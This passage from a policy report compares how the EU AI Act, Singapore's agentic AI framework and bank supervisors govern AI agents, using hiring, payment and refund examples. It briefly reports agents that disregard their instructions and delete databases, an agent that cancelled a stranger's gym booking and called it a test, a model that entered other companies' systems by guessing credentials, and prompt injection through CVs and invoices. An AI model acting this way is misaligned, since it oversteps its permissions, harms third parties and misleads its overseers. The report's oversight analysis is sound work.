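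The reasoning that helped Perplexity could hurt its users in a dispute over a mistaken purchase. If the user counts as the visitor when an agent visits a shop, the shop can argue that the user also ordered the size 9. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting laws against hacking and did not decide who pays for such mistakes, so a customer could still contest that argument.

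## The EU AI Act: rules by purpose applied to systems that act

Payment and contract law apply to an agent because of what it does, such as moving money out of an account. By contrast, the strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, depend mainly on what a system is for. A program that only ranks job applications therefore has to meet a long list of requirements, while an agent that can empty a company's bank account may have to meet almost none.

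The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems under detailed conditions, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest largely alone. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, and people's safety depends on it. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

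The relevant purpose is the one the provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation as sources for determining it. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for a final version.

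### Two agents in one company

Suppose a Dutch furniture maker uses two agents. The first, the screener, reads job applications, scores them, invites the best candidates to interviews and emails rejections to the others. The second, the payer, reads and pays suppliers' invoices and keeps their bank details up to date.

The screener is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering job applications. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved each rejection, since the European Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* likewise warns employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

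The Act exempts some systems that have a listed purpose but do only minor work, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or preparing material for a later assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document and register that decision. The screener does not qualify, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will do a job.

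The provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the screener into three agents that reformat applications, score them and send the emails. The Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Freshfields notes that a component stays outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable and its work is strictly procedural or preparatory. The reformatting agent would probably fail this test because the scores depend on its output.

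Nothing in Annex III covers paying suppliers, so the payer is probably not high-risk. The company must still help its staff understand AI, and the payer's provider must make sure people who exchange messages with the payer know it is an AI system. Neither duty limits what the payer can do with money. Suppose a fraudster poses as a timber supplier and emails new bank details. The payer updates the record and sends the fraudster €80,000, and the company still owes the real supplier €80,000.

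A small addition to the payer's job could put it on the list without changing how much money it can move. If it also chose which freelance designers to hire, it would be selecting people for work, which is a listed use. If it examined a self-employed carpenter's personal finances before paying a deposit, it might be assessing a person's creditworthiness, which is also listed. The same check on a limited company would not count, because that entry covers only people.

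The provider's advertising could also determine whether a system is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion, which could bring general-purpose chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules.

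Taken literally, the guidelines would also cover a company that uses an agent advertised as "one agent for HR, finance and sales" only to pay suppliers. That agent would be high-risk, while one sold only for accounts work would not, although both could send the same €80,000 to a fraudster. Regulators may well read the guidelines more narrowly.

### Duties on content and duties on conduct

Articles 9 to 15 apply to the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 26 to the deployer. The table separates duties on content, the focus of earlier AI governance, from duties on conduct, meaning what the system does in use. The Act requires none of this for the payer, so the last column shows what the company could ask for voluntarily.

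| Duty | Content or conduct | The screener | The payer, voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Both | Find and reduce foreseeable harm, such as rejecting people for career gaps caused by illness | Do the same for fraud and duplicate payments |
| Data (Article 10) | Content | Use representative data and check it for bias | Test on realistic invoices, including false ones |
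| Logs (Article 12) | Conduct | Automatically record events such as scores and rejections | Record each payment and each change of bank details |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Mostly content | State its accuracy, its limits and any groups it assesses less well | State what it can change and when it tends to fail |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Conduct | Let a recruiter understand, override and stop it | Let an accountant do the same |
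| Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | Both | Resist hidden instructions in a CV | Resist instructions in a false invoice |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Mostly conduct | Assign a trained overseer, monitor the agent, keep its logs and inform applicants | Assign an overseer, monitor the agent and keep its logs |

Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. But the article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These clearly include an unfair rejection but mostly exclude a company's loss to a fraudster, although a lawyer might invoke the right to property. So even if advertising made the payer high-risk, its provider might have to do little about the €80,000.

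Article 10 is the closest to the datasheets and bias audits of earlier AI governance. Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict conditions. The furniture maker could therefore test its screener for bias itself instead of relying on the provider's results.

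Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It does not require them to show which credential an agent used or whether an action can be undone, though an investigator would need both. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A discrimination claim can last much longer, so the furniture maker may need to keep some logs past the minimum.

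Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities, an instruction Knight Capital's staff did not have in 2012.

None of these articles expressly requires least privilege, a cap on actions or a way to undo them. A provider could adopt all three to reduce risks under Article 9, but it could also reasonably argue that better training data and a warning in the instructions are enough.

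### Article 14 and a long chain of actions

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
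- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

A provider can arrange this fairly easily when the system produces a score and waits. But suppose the screener works through 2,000 applications overnight and emails 1,800 rejections by 6 a.m. The recruiter finds that it misread a Polish carpentry certificate and wrongly rejected 60 people. The recruiter can override all 60 scores, but the applicants have already read their rejections, and some may accept other jobs. In the payer's case, correcting the supplier's record would not recover the €80,000.

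A delay can make overriding useful again. If software holds the 1,800 emails for two days, the recruiter can still change a decision before it affects anyone. At three minutes each, reading every rejected application would take 90 hours, while reading 100 chosen at random and the 150 closest to the pass mark would take 12.5 hours. The random 100 alone would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 60 mistakes, though reviewers often fail to recognise mistakes.

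Applicants would hardly notice two extra days. Suppliers would mind more, so the company could delay only payments to accounts whose details changed in the past month. The delay would have given someone time to phone the timber supplier, and ordinary invoices would still have gone through at once.

Stopping an agent in a safe state is harder. Suppose the payer is moving 300 supplier records to a new format, and deletes each old record before writing the new one. If an accountant presses the stop button between those two steps, one supplier will have no bank details. The agent should write the new record and check it before deleting the old one. A database can also group the steps into a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does.

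This works within one database, but a chain often runs through several companies' systems. If the agent halts after the bank has accepted a payment but before the accounts show it, the payer may send the money again after the restart, unless each payment has a unique reference, as the shop's refunds do. The provider therefore has to plan for a stop at every point in the chain, which is much more work than adding a stop button.

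Article 14 does not require an overseer to follow thousands of steps in order, which no one could do. An accountant could watch a few totals, such as the number of bank details the payer changed that day. The Act is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, and generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each rejection by a hiring agent.

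Article 14 can therefore work for fast agents if the provider builds in delays, alerts and safe stopping points. With only a dashboard and a stop button, the overseer will mostly learn about mistakes after they have taken effect.

### When a company turns a general-purpose agent to hiring

Many companies will not buy a specialised screener. Suppose the furniture maker already has a general-purpose agent, and its vendor has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from the agent's uses. A manager connects the agent to the applications mailbox and tells it to reject the weakest candidates.

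Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The furniture maker would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the agent complies with the Act, in addition to its duties as deployer. It would carry out that assessment itself, since the Act does not require an outside body to check hiring systems.

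The original vendor normally has to help, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the vendor out of the high-risk rules therefore also leaves the customer without help, and a furniture maker would struggle to document a model it did not build. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers. This might give the furniture maker some leverage, but a vendor that has excluded hiring has little reason to sign one.

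It is unclear how much use would change the agent's purpose. A manager who asks it to rank ten CVs one afternoon may have done so, or may only have broken the vendor's terms. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Meanwhile, the company's best protection is to deny the agent access to the applications mailbox, because a policy against using it for hiring would depend on every manager remembering the policy.

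The two companies may also answer to different regulators. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but national authorities supervise most deployers. If the agent discriminates against applicants, different authorities may have the vendor's test results and the furniture maker's logs.

### When the duties apply

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, shortly before many of them were due to start. The main dates are now:

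| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's enforcement powers over those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including the screener |
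| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still unfinished. Until those appear, the screener's provider has to work out for itself what a safe state is.

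Systems already on the market also get an exemption. If the provider sells the first copy of the screener in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. (If a system is for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

For agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers often replace the underlying model or connect an agent to new tools. Suppose the 2027 version only ranks applicants, and an update in 2028 lets it send the rejections. The scores might be identical, but a bad score could then lead to a rejection without a person involved. Regulators should treat that update as a significant change, although the amendments do not settle whether it is one.

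### How much other law fills the gap

The EU says its rules already give regulators the powers to deal with more capable AI. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that legal experts question how far those powers extend, after several models got out of tests and into real systems. In one case, a Google model entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing credentials.

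The Act arguably has a gap for an agent that makes payments, because the amount of money the agent can move does not affect its classification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes control over the data a system may reach from control over its actions as it takes them. If a law classified agents by their actions, the classification would depend on how much an agent can spend, whose records it can change and whether anyone can reverse the result.

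However, classifying by purpose is practical because a provider knows an agent's purpose before selling it, but not which accounts each customer will connect. The list also protects people who can do little to protect themselves. An applicant cannot inspect the screener, whereas the furniture maker can quickly set a €5,000 limit on the payer. These are good reasons not to apply the provider's duties to every payment agent, but weaker reasons for leaving out the deployer, which knows what the agent can reach.

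Defenders of the present rules can also point to the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the EU. Those duties could cover a model that breaks into other companies' systems, but an €80,000 fraud is far too small to count. Enforcement capacity is also limited. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

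Payment law helps more with this fraud. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a euro transfer matches the account number, and to warn the payer if it doesn't. The furniture maker's bank would probably have flagged the fraudster's account. But businesses can opt out of the check for payments they send in batches, and in this case the warning would go to an agent. The company has to make sure its payment software blocks the transfer after a mismatch, whatever the agent decides.

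Data protection law already limits the screener, so applicants have some protection before December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation allows only in limited circumstances decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and a rejection that no person considers is probably such a decision. The regulation also requires organisations to secure personal data and be able to restore it after an incident. If the payer deleted 300 supplier records, this duty would cover the 40 that belonged to sole traders and the names of contacts at the other firms, but not those firms' bank details or payment terms.

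The revised Product Liability Directive would not help the defrauded company, because only individuals can claim under it. It also would not help a rejected applicant who lost a salary, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

These laws fill much of the gap for people but less of it for businesses. A furniture maker that stands to lose its own money has a strong reason to limit the payer, so new rules would add little there. The harder case is a small supplier whose record the payer wrongly deletes. It can sue for its money but may run short of cash long before it wins, and the AI Act would not have required the furniture maker to test the payer or keep a log.

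The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. When it adds one, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the harm. The Act therefore already contains a test based on actions, but the Commission uses it to decide what to list, not to assess individual agents. Paying suppliers falls outside all eight areas, so bringing an agent that pays them under the high-risk rules would probably require the European Parliament and member states to amend the Act again.

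## Singapore's framework for AI agents: how a government widened its own guidance

The EU would probably have to amend a law to bring a payment agent under its strictest rules. Singapore can change its general AI guidance much faster because it is voluntary. The government published a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026 and revised it on 20 May and again on 5 June. An earlier framework, from 2019 and 2020, centred on whether decisions were explainable, transparent and fair. Comparing the two frameworks shows what the government thought it had to add once AI systems began to take actions.

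Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published both frameworks. It also acts as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and published the earlier framework under that name.

### Explainable, transparent and fair

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) aimed to turn ethical principles into measures that businesses could adopt. The second edition (2020) rests on two principles: decisions that involve AI should be as explainable, transparent and fair as possible, and people's safety and well-being should come first. Much of the practical advice concerns data and models. A company should know where its training data came from, check it for bias, and test the model on different demographic groups. One example is pymetrics, a supplier of hiring assessments that tested its models against the four-fifths rule.

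The 2020 framework also helps a company decide how closely people should be involved in an AI system's decisions, based on how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be. The company can have a person approve each decision, have someone supervise and take over if necessary, or let the system decide on its own. PDPC reasons that an online shop can recommend food without human involvement because a poor recommendation does little harm when customers decide for themselves whether to buy, but that reasoning fails if an agent also places the order.

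PDPC also considered AI that does more than give advice. Another of its examples is the ride-hailing company Grab, whose software made more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute without anyone approving them. Grab judged that people could not review each allocation at that speed and that a poor one rarely endangered anyone. A footnote adds that companies may also consider whether a harm is reversible.

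### What IMDA kept and what it added

AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers systems that generate text and images. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers systems that act. Its four parts contain guidance for organisations on assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and equipping users. The table compares it with the 2020 framework.

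| Subject | 2020 framework | 2026 framework for agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The organisation answers for the AI it uses | The same | Kept |
| Fairness | Bias in data and decisions | Also bias in actions, such as choosing a supplier | Reinterpreted |
| Explanation | How a model reached a decision | Also a log of each step, with a warning that the model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful | Reinterpreted |
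| Human involvement | Depends on the probability and severity of harm | Approval at chosen checkpoints, with audits of the approvers | Reinterpreted |
| Reversibility | A possible factor, in a footnote | A main factor in rating risk | Reinterpreted |
| Identity and permissions | No specific advice for AI systems | A separate identity and minimum permissions for each agent | Added |
| Testing | The model's accuracy, bias and robustness | Also its tool calls and whole sequences of actions | Added |

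Fairness gets less practical attention in the new framework than in the 2020 one. IMDA includes biased actions among five kinds of harm, but the new tests it lists do not compare results between groups of people. A company that follows only the new framework could therefore miss that a shopping agent gets worse prices for some customers. The company would need to take the group tests from the 2020 framework and apply them to prices paid as well as to decisions.

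### Rating a refund assistant before deployment

Under the first part, a deployer should consider whether a task needs an agent, since a fixed program may be safer. If the task does need one, the deployer should rate the risk by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do.

The possible harm depends on the setting, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, and its exposure to outside systems, where an attacker might plant instructions. The May revision added two reasons for a higher rating: another company supplies or runs the agent, or the system is complex, as when several agents hand work to one another.

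The hypothetical shop's refund assistant shows why it is better to rate each action separately. The shop might reach these results:

| Action | Access | Autonomy | Can the shop undo it? | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Reads one customer's data | Finds the order by its number | Nothing to undo, unless the data leaks | Automatic |
| Give $50 of store credit | Changes the shop's records | Follows a fixed rule | Yes, until the customer spends it | Automatic, with weekly spot checks |
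| Refund a card | Sends money through another company | Judges whether the complaint is valid | Only by asking for the money back | A person approves anything above $50 |
| Delete a customer's account | Changes several systems | Judges whether the request is genuine | Perhaps, from a backup | The assistant has no permission |

IMDA supplies the factors but no scores, weights or thresholds, so the $50 limit is the shop's own choice. One simple way to compare actions is

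expected loss per action = chance of an error × cost of the error

If one card refund in 1,000 is wrong and costs $50, the expected loss is 5 cents per refund. If one account deletion in 10,000 is wrong and costs $2,000 in repairs and lost business, the expected loss is 20 cents per deletion, four times as much even though the error is rarer. A backup that cuts the cost of a wrong deletion to $20 lowers that expected loss to a fifth of a cent. The owner should also consider the worst case, because a rare loss could be large enough to close the shop even when the average loss is small.

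After the rating, the deployer sets limits, including least privilege, a written procedure for the agent to follow, and a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department and listed in a central register. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The deployer then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

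Dayos, one of the companies in the framework, used a similar rating when it assigned its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

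The tiers are sensible, but their boundaries look doubtful. Dayos puts access requests in the automatic tier because it considers them fully reversible, but puts changes to permissions in the forbidden tier. Granting access usually means changing permissions, and Dayos does not explain the difference. Granting access also is not always fully reversible, because someone may copy confidential files before an engineer withdraws it.

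### Dividing responsibility

The second part covers who does what. IMDA suggests that senior managers in the deploying organisation decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents, security teams would set minimum protections and test the agents by trying to break in, and employees who use them would follow the rules and report faults.

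Outside the organisation deploying an agent, the chain includes the model developer, the platform supplier, the company that builds the finished agent, and the tool suppliers. IMDA's January version grouped platform suppliers with agent builders, and the May revision separated them. The separation is useful because the company that hosts an agent may have the logs, while the company that built it chose its instructions.

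The deployer remains accountable. IMDA advises it to cover security, performance and data protection in its contracts, and to ask suppliers for narrowly limited credentials and logs of tool calls. If a supplier refuses, the deployer should look for another one or give the agent less to do. For the refund assistant, the provider would supply the logs and disclose how the assistant handles data, while the shop would set the refund limits and name an employee responsible for them. Customers would need to know whom to contact if the assistant wrongly refused a refund.

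A large bank can insist on such terms more easily than a small shop. The framework also leaves open who pays when something goes wrong. A contract may settle that between the shop and its provider, but a customer who loses money did not sign it. The question had reached Singapore's Parliament by November, when MP Tin Pei Ling raised a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the minister Jasmin Lau replied that the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries.

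Accountability also requires people to properly review what they approve. IMDA advises deployers to require approval before irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions, and to keep each request short while making the risk clear. Because approvers get tired, the May revision suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping but does not prove it. The revision also advises blocking an action when nobody is available to approve it, which is a better default than letting the agent continue, at least where a delay does little harm.

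### Controls, tests and users

For the third part, IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt, because agents can disregard instructions, as the deleted databases showed. If an agent should not use a tool, the deployer should make the tool unavailable to it. Before deployment, the deployer should test whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. The deployer should repeat these tests, because the same request can produce different actions. It should then introduce the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and decide which alerts should halt the agent.

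The deployer should also decide in advance which changes require a new review. IMDA suggests that a new model or more autonomy may require a full review. A hiring agent that gained the power to send rejections might therefore need to be reviewed again. The EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether such a change would require a new review.

In one such test, Google and Singaporean agencies checked whether an agent helping citizens apply for social assistance would leave out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases it included them, which a test of whether it completed the form would have missed. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or operated as if it had to use everything it had received.

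In May, IMDA applied all four parts to OpenClaw, the program that Andrew's agent ran on at the gym. It advised organisations to enforce approvals through the system, to avoid leaving agents unsupervised for long, and to test the limits before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. An approval step might have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list if the request showed whose reservation it was. The gym case also shows how testing can go wrong, because the agent described its cancellation as a test. Deployers should try forbidden actions on a copy of a system or on records they own.

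The fourth part covers users. People outside the organization who deal with an agent, such as a shop's customers, should be told that it is an AI agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and which person they can contact. Employees who work with agents also need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to do essential work without them.

IMDA is less convincing when it gives "asking the user to double-check all information provided by the agent" as an example of a user's responsibility. An employee with access to the order system can do that, but a customer cannot. A shop that relied on such a notice would shift responsibility to the person least able to find the mistake.

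### CodeBuddy and the phased rollout

The May revision added IMDA's work on OpenClaw and 14 case studies involving other organisations. One describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, it can read files but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or use the network. Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for one with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also looks for suspicious commands and can ask for approval again even if the user has approved a similar one.

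Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This is odd, because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent may have wanted to avoid repeated prompts, and the check for suspicious commands reduces the danger, but a command that looks normal can still have the wrong target.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes to copy a database into a compressed backup file with the day's date in its name. The explanation is much easier to read than the command, and it is correct that the original database will not change. But it describes the operation as "read-only", although the command writes a file. If a backup from earlier that day has the same name, the command will normally overwrite it, and a user who trusted the explanation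 could lose a good backup. Tencent gives no figures on how often users refuse a request, or whether the explanations help them notice dangerous ones.

The other case study comes from the Government Technology Agency, or GovTech, which builds Singapore's digital public services. It introduced the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

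Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, prepared a list of approved connections and had testers attack its safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. It also adds approved connections gradually, starting with the design program Figma. After the first phase, GovTech let users run agents in a sandbox so they had fewer requests to approve, and dropped a complicated set-up that had discouraged developers from using the approved connections.

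This is better evidence than a policy document because it shows an organisation learning from use. But GovTech does not report how many errors or security incidents occurred, or what result would have delayed the second phase. Utah set measurable conditions for moving its acne pilot from each stage to the next. GovTech could have set a similar test, such as no unauthorised connections in three months.

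### Voluntary guidance and fixed rules

Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework as non-binding guidance. Other laws still apply, but ignoring the framework does not itself break the law. A legal duty would matter most when the harm would fall on a stranger, because companies then have the least reason to follow the framework voluntarily.

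Leaving thresholds to each company has a similar weakness. A company can rate its agent as low-risk to avoid expensive approvals, and nobody outside it has to check the rating. Still, IMDA could hardly set one figure for everyone, since a shop and a hospital should not have the same limits.

The case studies can't show whether the framework works. IMDA asked organisations for examples of responsible deployment, so those whose agents failed had little reason to reply. Most of the figures companies provide are about savings. Dayos cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000, and Cyber Sierra cut the time a questionnaire took from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. No case study compares the number of harmful actions before and after a company adopted the controls.

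Outside testers may provide better evidence. In October, IMDA released a starter kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). It also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). If accredited testers published their results in a common form, buyers could compare agents without relying on the makers' accounts.

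The main argument for voluntary guidance is that fixed rules would quickly become outdated. A government factsheet, IMDA (2020), already described the earlier framework as a "living document" that would change with the digital economy. The revision in May supports this argument, because within four months IMDA had used feedback from more than 60 companies to add coverage of newer payment protocols and risks from groups of agents, along with advice on managing changes. The EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late.

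The most important advice in Singapore's framework hardly changed between January and May. Both versions recommend a separate identity for each agent, the minimum necessary access, and human approval for irreversible actions. A law could require these three measures and leave the technical methods to guidance. The US market access rule already works this way for share trading. A general law for agents would be harder to write because agents are more varied than share orders. But it could start with a few actions that are easy to define, such as payments and permanent deletions.

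Singapore may yet move in that direction. In October, the minister Josephine Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Existing guidelines continue to apply to agents while the government reviews them, according to Tan (2026) in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

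## Bank supervision: from validating models to limiting agents' transactions

Payments are a natural place to start writing firm rules for agents, because banks already limit who can make them. Many banks require two employees to approve a large payment, and government supervisors inspect how banks manage their risks. For 15 years, however, the American guidance that came closest to covering AI dealt with whether a bank could rely on a model's estimates.

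The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued that guidance in April 2011. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017. It concerned "model risk", the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. A model, in this sense, turns data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

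The supervisors asked banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them and who had enough knowledge and standing to challenge the developers. Validators examined a model's design, including its assumptions and data. They also checked that it kept working as intended in use and compared its estimates with actual outcomes.

Suppose a model estimates a 2% chance of default for each of 1,000 loans. The bank should expect about 20 defaults. If the model is right and the loans are independent, the chance of 30 or more defaults is only about 2%, so a bank that sees 30 has good reason to look for a fault. Loans are not independent, since a recession hits many borrowers at once, and validators would have to allow for that. They can also rerun the model on old data or compare it with another model.

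This works well for estimates because the bank eventually learns the right answer, and because an estimate has no effect until the bank acts on it. If a bank discovers after a year that its model is too optimistic, it will have made some bad loans, but it can correct the model before making more.

An agent that pays invoices is much harder to check this way. It produces a series of actions, not a single number that can be compared with the true value, and the actions may differ the next time it receives the same request. Errors can also build up over many steps. The money may already be in a thief's account by the time anyone compares results with expectations.

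Validation can still help with parts of the job. For example, a bank can test the agent on 10,000 old invoices and count how often it misreads the account number. But even if it makes only ten such errors, the bank needs a way to stop the payments that would result from errors like these.

### The American revision of April 2026

The three supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, as well as models that banks buy from vendors. But it leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving".

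The guidance also leaves out software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Knight Capital's order router would probably have been excluded for this reason. Software that acts can therefore fall outside the guidance because it is too simple or too new. The market access rule provides a separate safeguard for share orders, but the bulletin contains nothing similar for an agent that makes payments.

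Coverage can extend to only part of a single decision. Suppose a large bank uses a statistical model to estimate whether applicants will repay a small loan, and an agent to approve the loans and pay out the money. Only the model is covered, so the validators could find its estimates excellent while the agent pays some borrowers twice.

Agents are excluded from the model guidance but still subject to the rest of banking supervision. Banks must operate safely and control who can move money, whatever software they use, and supervisors can intervene if they do not. But banks lack a description of how to do this for an agent. The exclusion may make little difference, because the guidance is weak even where it applies. The OCC states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

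The supervisors also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request asks the public for evidence and views but imposes no duties, so guidance on agents would have to come later.

Leaving agents out was defensible, because including them might have led banks to write long validation reports about agents' accuracy and treat these as proof that the agents were safe to connect to a payment system. But banks are going ahead without waiting for guidance. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector said they were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along.

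### One payment under the FSB's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, has addressed agents directly. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft dated 10 June, sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Several are familiar from older AI governance, such as keeping training data accurate and choosing explainable systems where feasible. For systems that are hard to explain, the FSB suggests "compensating controls", such as using them only for lower-risk work until the concerns ease.

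For agents, most of the protection comes from those other controls. The FSB suggested that firms give each agent its own identifier, define actions that it must never take or that need a person's approval, and limit its contact with other systems until the firm is confident that it is safe. For financial transactions, especially those involving customers' money, it also suggested human approval or dual authorisation (normally two people approving separately) above a certain value, restricted access to payment systems, and a record of each transaction.

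Suppose a bank lets an agent prepare payments for business customers. The FSB's draft gives no amounts, so the bank sets its own, and requires one employee's approval above $1,000 and two employees' above $25,000. A bakery sends a message asking the bank to pay $48,000 for an oven. The payment might go like this:

1. The agent logs in under its own identifier. The bank's register shows which tools it may use and which employee is responsible for it.
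2. The agent tries to add the oven maker as a new payee. The bank prohibits agents from doing this, so the software refuses. An employee phones the bakery, using a number already on file, and then adds the account.
3. The agent prepares the payment. The software sees that it is above $25,000 and holds it.
4. Two employees each compare the bakery's message with the amount and the account number. Neither sees the other's decision first.
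5. An employee sends the payment. The agent has no credential for the payment system, so it could not have sent the money itself.
6. Software that the agent cannot alter records the request, the agent's identifier, both approvals and the payment system's reply.
7. Later, the bank examines how its employees have been approving payments.

Step 2 would probably have prevented the €80,000 fraud on the furniture maker, whose agent could change a supplier's bank details without approval. Step 5 is the strictest control and the most expensive in staff time, since an agent saves little work if an employee has to send every payment. A bank could compromise by letting a separate, fixed program send small payments that meet all the conditions. This would be a legitimate choice, because the FSB describes its practices as a menu.

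How much the second approver adds depends on whether the two people really decide independently. If each of them misses a fraudulent payment with probability q, both miss it with probability

q × q = q²

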